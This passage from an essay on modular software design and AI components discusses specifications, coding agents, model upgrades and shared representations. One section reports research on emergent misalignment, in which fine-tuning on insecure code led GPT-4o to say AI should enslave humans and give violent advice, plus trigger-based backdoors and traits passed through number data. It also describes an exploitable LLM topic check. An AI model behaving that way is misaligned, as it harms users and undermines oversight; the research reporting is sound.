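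The organisation of human knowledge can't settle the matter, since both of them would expect human experts to work in separate fields. Useful evidence would come from learners with different limits. A commenter on the exchange suggested training two networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, with connections between their inner layers, to see how strong the connections become. Strong connections alone wouldn't prove much, because extra connections can help just by making a network bigger. The experimenters would also have to connect each network to an untrained one of the same size and compare accuracy.

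Another test would be to train models of several sizes on the same chemistry material, with and without added law, Greek and traffic data. If Drexler is right, the added data should help with chemistry only a little at any size, but if Shah is right, it should help more as the models get larger and can use more distant connections.

Some evidence already favours Drexler. Han and colleagues studied language models whose training imposed no division between domains, and found that the most important neurons overlapped little from one domain to another. But this separation may come from the human writing the models were trained on, which people had already sorted into subjects. The method also compared pairs of nearly identical problems, so it could miss general machinery that works the same way on both.

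Even if Drexler is right about tasks, it doesn't follow that AI will be divided into separate systems. One network can contain weakly connected parts, as the models that Han and colleagues studied seem to. Sparse links between the parts would make them easier to split into separate systems, but developers would still need a reason to do so.

### When AI writes the software

The contrast between human-written software and learned AI is also fading, because AI now writes some software. According to the news outlet Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions that September. The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, so they still have to understand some of the code but no longer have to hold each line in mind while writing it.

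AI agents also have limits. A model can take in only a finite amount of text at once, known as its context window, and may use that text less well as it grows longer. An agent starting a new session remembers nothing from the last one unless the surrounding software has saved it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. A human programmer may remember that a strange rounding rule was a temporary fix for a broken sensor, while a new agent sees only the rule. A module with a clear boundary therefore helps agents for much the same reason it helped people, though the module can be larger.

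Some evidence suggests that code written for human readers also suits AI. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to tidy 5,000 short Python programs without changing what they did. Each program had a score from CodeHealth, a commercial metric of how easily people can understand code. The models were 15 to 30 per cent less likely to break programs with healthy scores, but Claude Code, the most capable agent in the experiment, showed no significant difference. Several of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the metric. The programs were also only 60 to 120 lines long, so the results provide little evidence about how to divide a large system.

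Unhealthy code may also take more tokens to process. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found initial signs of this with one model. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 proposed changes written by agents and found that the score predicted how many tokens their reviews used, although the main analysis didn't adjust for file size.

An experiment with whole programs gives more direct evidence about modules. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rebuild existing programs, working either alone or as a main agent with several subordinates. The teams wrote code with more files and shorter functions. In long runs on a tool that displays differences between files, the lone agent put nearly everything in one file, and the team finished 16.2 percentage points higher on hidden tests. On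 two other programs, where the lone agent had divided its own code, the team finished 0.6 points ahead on one and 20.4 points behind on the other.

The researchers instructed the main agent in the long runs to give each subordinate its own module, which helps explain the tidier structure. When they gave a lone agent the same instruction on the first program, the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. The link between modules and scores is only a correlation across three programs, and the teams' code sometimes broke where modules depended closely on one another. Newer models also divided their code more when working alone. That might mean modules are useful even to capable agents, or that the models have learned to imitate human programmers more closely.

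Conway's law may therefore apply to agents as well. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes testing this by mapping which agents delegate to which and which share context, then checking whether these maps help predict the software's structure after allowing for communication between people. *The Specification Gap* (2026) treats a set of coding agents as the organisation and their shared specification as its communication. If the law does hold for agents, it will constrain designs much less than it did for human organisations, because a developer can reorganise agents by editing a prompt instead of moving people between departments.

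### What happens to service boundaries

Software architects disagree about what this means for services. Michael Nygard regards microservices as a technical solution to an organisational problem, because they let a startup hire many more programmers without everyone having to coordinate. With AI agents, the same company may want fewer programmers who each look after more code. The existing service boundaries then become an obstacle, because small features get built faster but products that span many services are still slow to build. The boundaries are also hard to remove, since teams don't offer to abolish the services they exist to run. Nygard wants each developer to own larger units of code. He also wants companies to keep interface specifications where coding agents can't edit them, because agents readily change interfaces that other services depend on.

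Richardson (2026), in *Q&A about my Explore DDD designing microservices workshop*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that companies will outgrow monoliths sooner because agents produce changes faster, and that agents work better on the smaller codebase of a single service. He sells training and advice on microservices and gives no measurements for either claim. But he warns against dividing software too finely, for example into one service per team member. He and Nygard might well agree about a company that has already done that.

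Wang and colleagues go furthest, proposing to remove many code-level boundaries and let agents see the whole repository, with automatic penalties to steer their edits. One penalty rises with the number of modules that depend on the code an agent would change, and another discourages joining pieces of code with dissimilar purposes. Calculating these penalties still requires modules, so the proposal replaces firm boundaries with soft ones. They accept that soft boundaries aren't enough for medical devices, financial ledgers and aviation.

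Nygard focuses mainly on how many people have to coordinate, Richardson on how fast changes arrive and how much code an agent handles well, and Wang and colleagues on what an agent can see. A company could compare these considerations directly by merging some of its services, leaving others alone, and measuring how long its agents take to make similar changes in each group and how often they break something. None of the three describes such a trial.

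## Specifications and why learned components lack them

Michael Nygard advises keeping interface specifications where coding agents can't edit them, which requires the components to have specifications. A model that detects pedestrians or summarises contracts doesn't have one in the sense that the bookshop's pricing module does. This matters to the argument from software history because independent teams, independent change and reuse all depend on people knowing what a part is supposed to do.

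### What a specification makes possible

The output of a function that sorts a list of numbers must be in ascending order and contain exactly the numbers in the input, including any repeats. For the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the only correct output is 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. A short program can check both conditions for any list, regardless of how the function sorts.

A programmer who wants the cheapest book can therefore sort the prices and take the first one without reading the sorting code. Someone else can replace the sorting method with a faster one, and code that relies only on the two conditions will still work. If the shop shows the wrong book, the engineers can compare each part's input with its output. If the sorting function received a complete list and returned it in the wrong order, the bug is in that function.

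*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between describing a task and saying how to check a solution. The equation *x*³ − *x* = 0 defines the task clearly, and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is also clear, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell from the question that "the Mississippi" is wrong. A request for a poem in Shakespeare's style is vague about both the task and how to check the result. A function with random output can still have an exact specification. For example, a function that shuffles a list can be required to make every order equally likely.

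People can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but nobody can write the criterion as a rule about pixels, so developers train a model instead. They expect the model to be wrong sometimes, so one missed pedestrian doesn't show that it is defective, as one misordered list would for a sorting function. Contract summaries are even harder to judge, because two lawyers may disagree about whether a summary should mention the notice period, and summaries with and without it may both be acceptable.

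### Tax returns and captions

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares a program that prepares tax returns with a system that writes captions for images, each made of three components. The tax program works out a person's income, then the deductions, then the text of the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income component. Fixing it may expose a bug that was already in another component but had been hidden by the income error.

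The captioning system has equally tidy interfaces. A detector lists the objects in the image with a confidence score for each. A language model, which never sees the image, uses those words to write 500 plausible sentences. A ranker then picks the sentence that best fits the image. Separate teams could build these components and run them as microservices. But the system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake" when there was no blender in it. The detector had reported a blender with a low score of 0.57, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. No rule determines which component should have handled the uncertain detection.

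Kästner and colleagues argue that specifications let engineers deduce how a whole system will behave. If every component gives the right output for the input it receives, so does the system. Engineers can't deduce a system's accuracy from its components' accuracy in the same way. Suppose three components are each right on 95 of 100 inputs, and any mistake spoils the result. The system is right on 95 if all three fail on the same inputs, but on only 85 if they fail on different ones. If later components can repair earlier mistakes, the system could be right on more than 95. Each component's accuracy figure also holds only for inputs like those in its test, and changing an earlier component may change the inputs that later ones receive.

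The blender example comes from *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to know which component to improve, so they paid online workers to simulate better ones. For 1,000 images, the workers corrected the detector's list of objects and activities, removed clumsy or absurd sentences from the language model's output, and picked the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, and workers then judged the new captions. All the corrections together cost $1,850.

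| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but improving the ranker helped more. Correcting the activities didn't help, partly because the language model turned correct verbs into sentences like "A woman holding an office". Some corrections made individual captions worse. One image showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, and the original caption put the bear on top of a computer. The researchers removed the computer from the word list, since the image didn't contain one, and gave the remaining words full confidence. The new caption described a person wearing glasses, although the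 image showed no person, apparently because the language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses.

Such reversals had little effect on the total. The loss from correcting activities was 7 images in 1,000. Correcting the three components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and correcting them together gained 29.1. So on average, better components made a better system. The study is stronger evidence that designers can't easily guess which component limits a system than that improving a component usually makes the system worse.

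### How a better component can make a worse system

In a 2015 paper on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning, Sculley and colleagues described a similar problem, which they called entanglement and summed up as "changing anything changes everything". *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) explains that a change early in a system alters the inputs to later parts, so what those parts learned may no longer apply. For example, a new detector might give a score of 0.9 to objects that the old one scored at 0.6. A ranker trained on the old scores would then misjudge those objects, even if the new detector finds more of the right ones.

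Suppose one model reads the total from each scanned invoice, and another checks the figure before the company pays. The reader gets 80 of 100 invoices right. Most of its 20 mistakes are missing decimal points, which the checker has learned to put back. The checker repairs 18 of the 20 and leaves the correct figures alone, so 98 payments are right. The company then installs a better reader, which gets 90 right but makes different mistakes, sometimes copying a plausible figure from the wrong line. The checker repairs only 1 of these 10 mistakes, so the number of correct payments falls from 98 to 91 even though the new reader makes half as many mistakes.

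In a conventional program, a missing decimal point would be a bug, and the team would know from the specification to fix it in the reader. Nothing in the checker's training separated its own job from compensating for the reader's recurring errors.

The company could retrain the checker on the new reader's output, and would get back to 98 if the checker then repaired 8 of the 10 mistakes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, study cases where retraining isn't enough. Let *v* be an upstream model, *w* a downstream model that uses its output, and ℓ a model's error on its own test. Replacing *v* with *v*′ is a self-defeating improvement if

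ℓ(*v*′) < ℓ(*v*) but ℓ(*w*′) > ℓ(*w*),

where *w*′ is the downstream model after retraining. To see how this can happen, compare four levels of downstream error:

- *L*₀, the lowest error that any method could reach
- *L*₁, the lowest that any method could reach using the upstream model's output
- *L*₂, the lowest that a downstream model of the chosen type could reach using that output
- *L*₃, the error of the downstream model that the developers actually trained

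The avoidable error then splits into three parts:

*L*₃ − *L*₀ = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁) + (*L*₃ − *L*₂).

If an upgrade makes the total larger, at least one part must have grown. Wu and colleagues call *L*₁ − *L*₀ the upstream error. It grows when the new output omits something the downstream model needs. For example, a model that tells cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs alike, but that representation would be useless to a downstream model that identifies breeds.

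The downstream approximation error, *L*₂ − *L*₁, grows when the upstream output contains the necessary information but the downstream model can't use it. In one illustration, the upstream model places examples on a plane and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model places the points closer to their true positions, but separating the classes then requires a curve. The downstream estimation error, *L*₃ − *L*₂, grows when the downstream model could use the new output but has too little data to learn how. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a curved boundary and only six training examples.

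With two upstream models, the best version of one depends on the other. Wu and colleagues therefore split the upstream error again, into a part caused by a poor match between the two models and a part that would remain even if the second were the ideal partner for the first. For example, one spam filter might judge the text of an email and a weaker one might judge the sender. If developers change the weaker filter until its verdicts are identical to the other's, it becomes more accurate, but a model that combines the two verdicts no longer gets any information about the sender.

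Wu and colleagues also tested a system of the kind that self-driving cars use. One model estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and two detectors use its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The distance model predicts disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the left and right images. Nearby objects shift much more than distant ones. The researchers trained the old version to reduce distance errors and the new version to reduce disparity errors. The test also measured disparity error, which averaged 1.28 for the old version and 1.21 for the new one. The researchers then trained two kinds of detector on each version's output. The scores below are average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better.

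| Detector | Old distance model | New distance model | Perfect distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on nearby ones | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on nearby ones | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

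The new distance model was better within 20 metres and worse beyond that. Most cars are farther away, so the car detectors received worse distance information about most cars. The pedestrian detectors were tested only on people within 20 metres, so they should have benefited. But they had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new distance model helped both detectors.

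Perfect distances would have raised every score by a wide margin, so the detectors could benefit from more accurate distances. But the distance model's test counted errors that mattered little to the car detectors. A careful team could choose a better test, but only by finding out what the detectors need, and software teams use information hiding largely to avoid needing such knowledge of one another's work. A model that serves thousands of applications can't have a test that suits them all.

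### Software specifications are partial too

Programmers might reply that real software rarely has a textbook specification. Most documentation is informal and incomplete, and users come to rely on behaviour it doesn't describe. The Google engineer Hyrum Wright observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe, whether or not it is documented. This is known as Hyrum's law. For example, a sorting function might happen to keep books with equal prices in their original order. If the shop's front page relies on this to show new books first, a faster sorting method could break that order while still meeting both conditions.

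Abstractions also "leak", a term the programmer Joel Spolsky popularized, meaning that they expose details they should hide. For example, a request to the pricing service looks like an ordinary function call, but a network failure exposes the difference.

Kästner and colleagues accept most of this. They point to WordPress, the blogging software, where separate plugins edit the same post. One plugin turns ":]" into a smiley and another turns "[:weather:]" into a forecast. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the ":]" at the end of "[:weather:]", and the weather plugin no longer recognizes the tag. In a house with automatic heating, fans and windows, the devices interact through the air in the room, and nobody could realistically specify all the effects. Engineers divide such systems anyway and expect to resolve some conflicts later.

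They answer that software engineers can still write a specification when they need one, at least in principle. After the front page breaks, the team can decide whether the sorting function must preserve the order of items with equal prices, write that down and assign blame accordingly. For a contract summariser, the team could require every summary to include the termination date. That rule is useful, but no list of such rules would be enough to determine whether every possible summary is good.

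The argument is persuasive, but it conflates two things that AI components can lack: a standard for judging outputs and a good reason to expect the component to meet it. Stoica and colleagues show the same sorting task as a Python program and as a request to ChatGPT. The program and the model have the same specification, and a user can check their answers equally easily. But the model has no code from which an engineer could work out that it will always sort correctly. A hand-written program that recommends books, on the other hand, has readable code but no clear standard for a good recommendation. So whether there is a clear standard depends more on the task than on whether people wrote the component or trained it.

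The argument from software history is somewhat weaker for tasks without a clear standard, because teams can't safely change or reuse a component based on its description alone. An undivided model is no better specified, but it has fewer boundaries to test. Kästner and colleagues add that developers usually divide learned systems for other reasons, namely to build in knowledge about the task and to reuse existing models. In the captioning contest, some teams divided the task and others trained a single model. The analogy is much stronger where software can automatically check a component's output, such as code with thorough tests.

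### When the model behind an application changes

This matters in practice when companies update commercial language models. Developers can keep using an old version of a software library, but a company that sells access to a model can switch it off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models and estimates that 82 per cent came after the shutdown date. Some of these applications may no longer have been in use, and human coders classified only 40 per cent of the late changes as repairs to a live product. One application failed without any visible error and identified every dog as a golden retriever. Advance notice helped, as only about one change in seven was late when OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing its Assistants API.

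A missing model is an ordinary interface failure, and most of these developers fixed it by changing a name. The median change added six lines for applications that only sent prompts and nearly 700 for those that used a fine-tuned model. The lack of a specification matters more once the application is running again, because its developers may not know what the new model does differently. Only 4.5 per cent of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a test suite.

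*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compares GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol question by question. Xu and Wu asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a change on a question as reliable if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. GPT-5.5's average score on hard mathematics was 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but it did reliably worse on 6 per cent of the questions. All nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither near zero nor near perfect, so reliable changes may be less common in everyday work.

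Part of the loss came from formatting. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored surface formatting. A human reader might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could fail. Conventional software has this problem too. Xu and Wu cite research showing that libraries can break programs while keeping the same interface.

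Predicting which answers an update will make worse is difficult. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates to open models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to an answer helped more often. Neither method worked best for every update. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky questions back to the old model, which requires keeping it.

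The effect of a model upgrade also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. For nearly all the model families, an upgrade turned far more correct judgements into wrong ones with one standard prompt than with another. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a behavioural specification that a new model may interpret differently. A user query may pass through a safety check, a classifier, a rewriter and a formatting step, and developers must retest each one after an upgrade.

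*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moves its application to a new model. Its engineers run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until everything passes, then test the application's normal workload. The first migration took a couple of months, and the company reports that this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. The tests serve as a partial specification, covering only the cases that someone thought to include.

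### Putting specifications back

Many developers now require models to return data in a fixed format, called a schema. A schema can guarantee that a reply has a price field containing a number, but the number may still be wrong. Developers can also add a contract, which consists of preconditions that must hold before the program calls the model and postconditions that must hold before it uses the reply.

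*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the contracts at 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model. AI agents that had not seen the code worked out what each contract ought to contain, other agents extracted what the code actually enforced, and human reviewers checked the results. The programs made some check both before and after the call at 82 per cent of the places, but 63 per cent of the necessary conditions were missing, incomplete or too weakly enforced. Only 5.3 per cent of the places met their whole contract.

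In STORM, a research program, a model decides whether a topic is appropriate. The prompt instructs it to answer "Yes." or to say "No" with a reason. But the program rejects a topic only if the reply begins with a capitalised "No", so any other reply, even a refusal to answer, approves it. Weng and colleagues found 60 faults like this that looked exploitable and triggered 38 of them in practice. Small code changes stopped all 38. This is encouraging because the program only had to recognise a valid reply and reject everything else, so nobody had to specify what a good judgement about a topic would be.

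Weng and colleagues rank such conditions by how reliably they hold. A check in the code is stronger than a request in the prompt, because the request fails whenever the model ignores it, while the check fails only if it has a bug. The strongest option is to withhold the ability altogether, for instance by never giving the model a tool that deletes files.

Contracts can also cover sequences of actions. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up the same reservation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) handles duties that an agent must fulfil later, and keeps a contract active until the required response arrives. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) proposes listing the inputs each agent needs and the outputs it must produce, such as a log from a reviewing agent. Checking these rules can show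 that an agent looked up a reservation or wrote a review, but not that the customer wanted to cancel or that the review found the important bug.

Developers still put many of their rules in prompts, where nothing stops the rules from contradicting each other. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, analysed the 1,490-line prompt behind a version of the coding agent Claude Code and labelled 21 conflicts, overlaps and ambiguities. In four cases, general instructions to always use a to-do tool clashed with instructions never to use it while saving code changes. A person would probably read the narrower rule as an exception, and the model may too, but the rule isn't written as one. Mason judged that a program could have detected 20 of the 21 from the text without using a language model.

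Schuler and colleagues propose placing explicit checkpoints, which they call symbolic seams, between learned components. A seam would check the format of whatever passes through it, apply a numbered version of the company's rules and record the decision. It could also check statistical guarantees, such as that about 70 per cent of the objects a detector scores at 0.7 are really there. After replacing a component, engineers would recheck only that component and the seams around it. They illustrate the proposal with an imagined office assistant rather than an experiment.

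Seams might have caught a detector that changed its scoring scale. They could easily have missed the invoice problem, because the new reader would have passed any format check and scored better on accuracy. To catch it, someone would have had to write down which kinds of mistake the checker could repair, and the company might not have known that until the payments went wrong.

In *Loosely-Structured Software*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) prefer to accept much of this uncertainty. They note that everyone who uses a fixed contract has to keep up with its changes, and they would instead let agents agree on interfaces in ordinary language while the system runs. That could spare developers some maintenance, but engineers replacing an agent would have no fixed contract to test the new one against.

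## Representations shared between AI components

A contract between two AI components covers what they pass to each other, but not what they already share. Both may run on the same weights, or a developer may have fine-tuned both from one base model. Either way, they are likely to encode things in similar ways and make similar mistakes.

Software services can also share code. If the bookshop's pricing, payment and stock services all handle dates with the same library, a collection of ready-made code, and that library gets leap years wrong, all three may fail on 29 February. But AI components can share far more than a date library, and fine-tuning one can have effects that people wouldn't expect from editing a library.

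### Three degrees of sharing

AI components share the most when they are the same weights given different prompts, like the orchestrator, readers, aggregator and writer that Câmara and colleagues built. The closest equivalent in software is a group of services that call the same library. But an engineer can look up which library functions the payment service calls, and a fault in the leap-year function can't affect a service that never uses it. Weights have no comparable list of functions to check. A shared model also performs nearly all of the computation for every role, whereas a library performs only a small part of each service's.

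Variants fine-tuned from one base model share less. They resemble forks, copies of a library that different teams edit for their own purposes. Both inherit the faults of the original. Hopkins and colleagues found that training a base model to meet one definition of fairness changes the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in models fine-tuned from it, even if their developers use another definition. But the effects of an edit are easier to trace in a fork. An engineer who changes the leap-year function can check in the code whether the time-zone function depends on it, whereas fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, and no one can tell from the weights what else has changed.

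Separately trained models share no weights, but their representations may still resemble each other. They are like date libraries that two teams wrote independently after reading the same textbook. If the textbook is wrong about leap years, both libraries will be wrong. Repairing a shared library fixes every service that uses it, but these teams must each repair their own library, and may not know that the other's needs repair too.

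Running every role on the same weights also removes one reason for dividing software, which is to add copies of one service without copying the rest. The bookshop wanted to do this with its catalogue search at Christmas. If a single model handles searches, customer emails and stock queries, any copy can do any of those jobs, so the company can run more copies of the model.

### Drexler's revision

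In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler revisited his 2019 report. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that language models showed how a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He summarised the lesson as "Generality facilitates specialization." Developers adapt the general model to each task with prompts and further training.

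Drexler still thinks the abstract services model fits, though a forecast about functions was almost certain to fit. He gives up his expectation that separate systems would perform those functions. He also now says that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the 2019 report's argument that a single general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services.

A specialised AI component often starts as a copy of a general model, which developers then narrow to one task. It may keep most of the general model's other abilities. A payment service, by contrast, doesn't start as a copy of the whole shop's software.

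Drexler kept one prediction about structure, that the best general-purpose language systems would very likely use several models. ChatGPT fits this prediction because it combines several. But these models can be variants of one base model, so their number is a poor measure of how separate they are.

### When narrow training spreads

The best evidence that fine-tuning can affect behaviour unrelated to the training task comes from an experiment with insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the answer did not mention. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks.

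The researchers then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In some it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

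The effect didn't appear in two of their control experiments. One fine-tuned the model on secure code. The other used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Because the code in the second experiment was identical, the researchers infer that the model generalizes the intent that the examples seem to imply.

The misalignment could matter even for a component that only writes code and is never asked about philosophy, because misaligned answers became more frequent when the researchers asked for them as Python text or in JSON, a data format that programs often use to exchange information. A tester who chats with the component in plain English might therefore underestimate how often it will misbehave inside a product. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when a request contained a certain trigger, such as a specific word.

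Other teams have replicated the finding by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including rank-1 adapters. But the kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice mostly recommend harmful things.

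Researchers disagree about why training a model to behave badly in code can make it behave badly everywhere. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one account, in which different fine-tuned models converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. Behaving badly everywhere is a more stable solution than behaving badly only in code, and it fits the training examples better. On this account, the bad behavior spreads as a direct result of shared representations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training.

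Betley and colleagues have evidence against erosion as the full explanation. They fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and behave safely. It also gave misaligned answers, and more often than the finished version did. But they had to hide each question inside the code of a web application to get usable answers, and they tested only one base model this way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that each account rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

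### Traits that pass through numbers

Variants of one base model can also affect each other through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues used a "teacher" model that liked owls to generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers alone came to prefer owls as well, but only if it had the same base model as the teacher. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the traits that pass to the student include broad misalignment.

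One proposed explanation is that a network's representations link unrelated words, so training it to produce certain numbers also makes "owl" more likely. Models from the same base would share these links. According to a Nature Asia press release, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and note that a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than most.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) later found the effect to be fragile. They told a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else and used 10,000 of the rest to train an adapter for a fresh copy of the model. Then they asked the copy 50 questions, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves. The table shows the results after training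 on numbers from a model told that it loved wolves, with an adapter of rank 32 (the rank sets the adapter's size). The system prompt is a standing instruction that here tells the model its name.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
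| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

The trait transferred strongly only when the two prompts matched, and the strength of the transfer also depended on the size of the adapter. When both prompts were the Qwen prompt, the figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. Some animals, such as dolphins, showed no effect at any rank, and neither did the Llama 3.1 model. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter.

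Nief and colleagues correctly conclude that this is an unstable way to transfer traits, but the conditions that favour it are common in products. Developers often make variants with adapters, and they have good reason to train a component with the system prompt it will have in use. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the study can't show what happened with the GPT-4.1 models that Cloud and colleagues used.

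When a company uses one variant of a base model to write training data for another, the data can pass on a trait even if the company reads every line and finds nothing wrong. It could avoid the problem by generating the data with a variant of a different base model. Conventional software has no equivalent. A file of random numbers from the pricing service can't make the stock service round prices the way the pricing service does.

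### How alike separately trained models become

Different bases may still have similarities. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, their representations become more alike, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Under this hypothesis, the networks converge because they all model the same world, and the name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

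*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. Global measures compare how all the items are arranged in two representations. Even unrelated networks score above zero on these measures, and the scores rise with the number of neurons in a layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck.

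A local measure depends only on which items are close together. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, for example, a researcher could find the 10 nearest pictures according to a vision model and the 10 captions nearest to its own according to a language model, then count how many belong to the same pairs. About 1 per cent would match by chance (10/1,023).

The researchers corrected both kinds of measure for 204 pairs of vision and language models. They repeatedly shuffled the captions, recomputed the similarity and counted only the excess over the shuffled scores. Before the correction, the main global measure rose steadily with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores did not rise systematically with model size. For the local measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So as models improve, they become more alike in placing a photo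 of a spaniel near a photo of a terrier, but not in how far they place both from a photo of a bus. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the raw scores. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an average similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about reality, so much of the similarity must come from their common design. The study used the same global measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the conflicting results are compatible because the measures correspond to stricter and looser criteria for calling two representations alike.

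Even when language models agree, they may have learned patterns in text more than facts about the world. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models grouped ideas that share a topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms whose wording disguised the connection. The paper suggests that the models have mostly learned which words occur together in similar training texts. For anyone combining models as components, this matters as much as a shared understanding of the world would, because if the texts repeat a misconception, all of the models may learn it.

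### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose two AI components look for faults in invoices, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If they miss faults independently, both will miss the same one in only 1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1). More generally, if each checker misses a share *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both checkers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The second checker therefore misses 55 per cent of the faults that the first one misses. It is still worth having, since it cuts misses by 45 per cent, but an independent checker would cut them by 90 per cent. The table gives the number of faults in a million that get past both.

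| Each checker misses | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 19,000 | 55,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,090 | 5,050 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 101 | About 500 |

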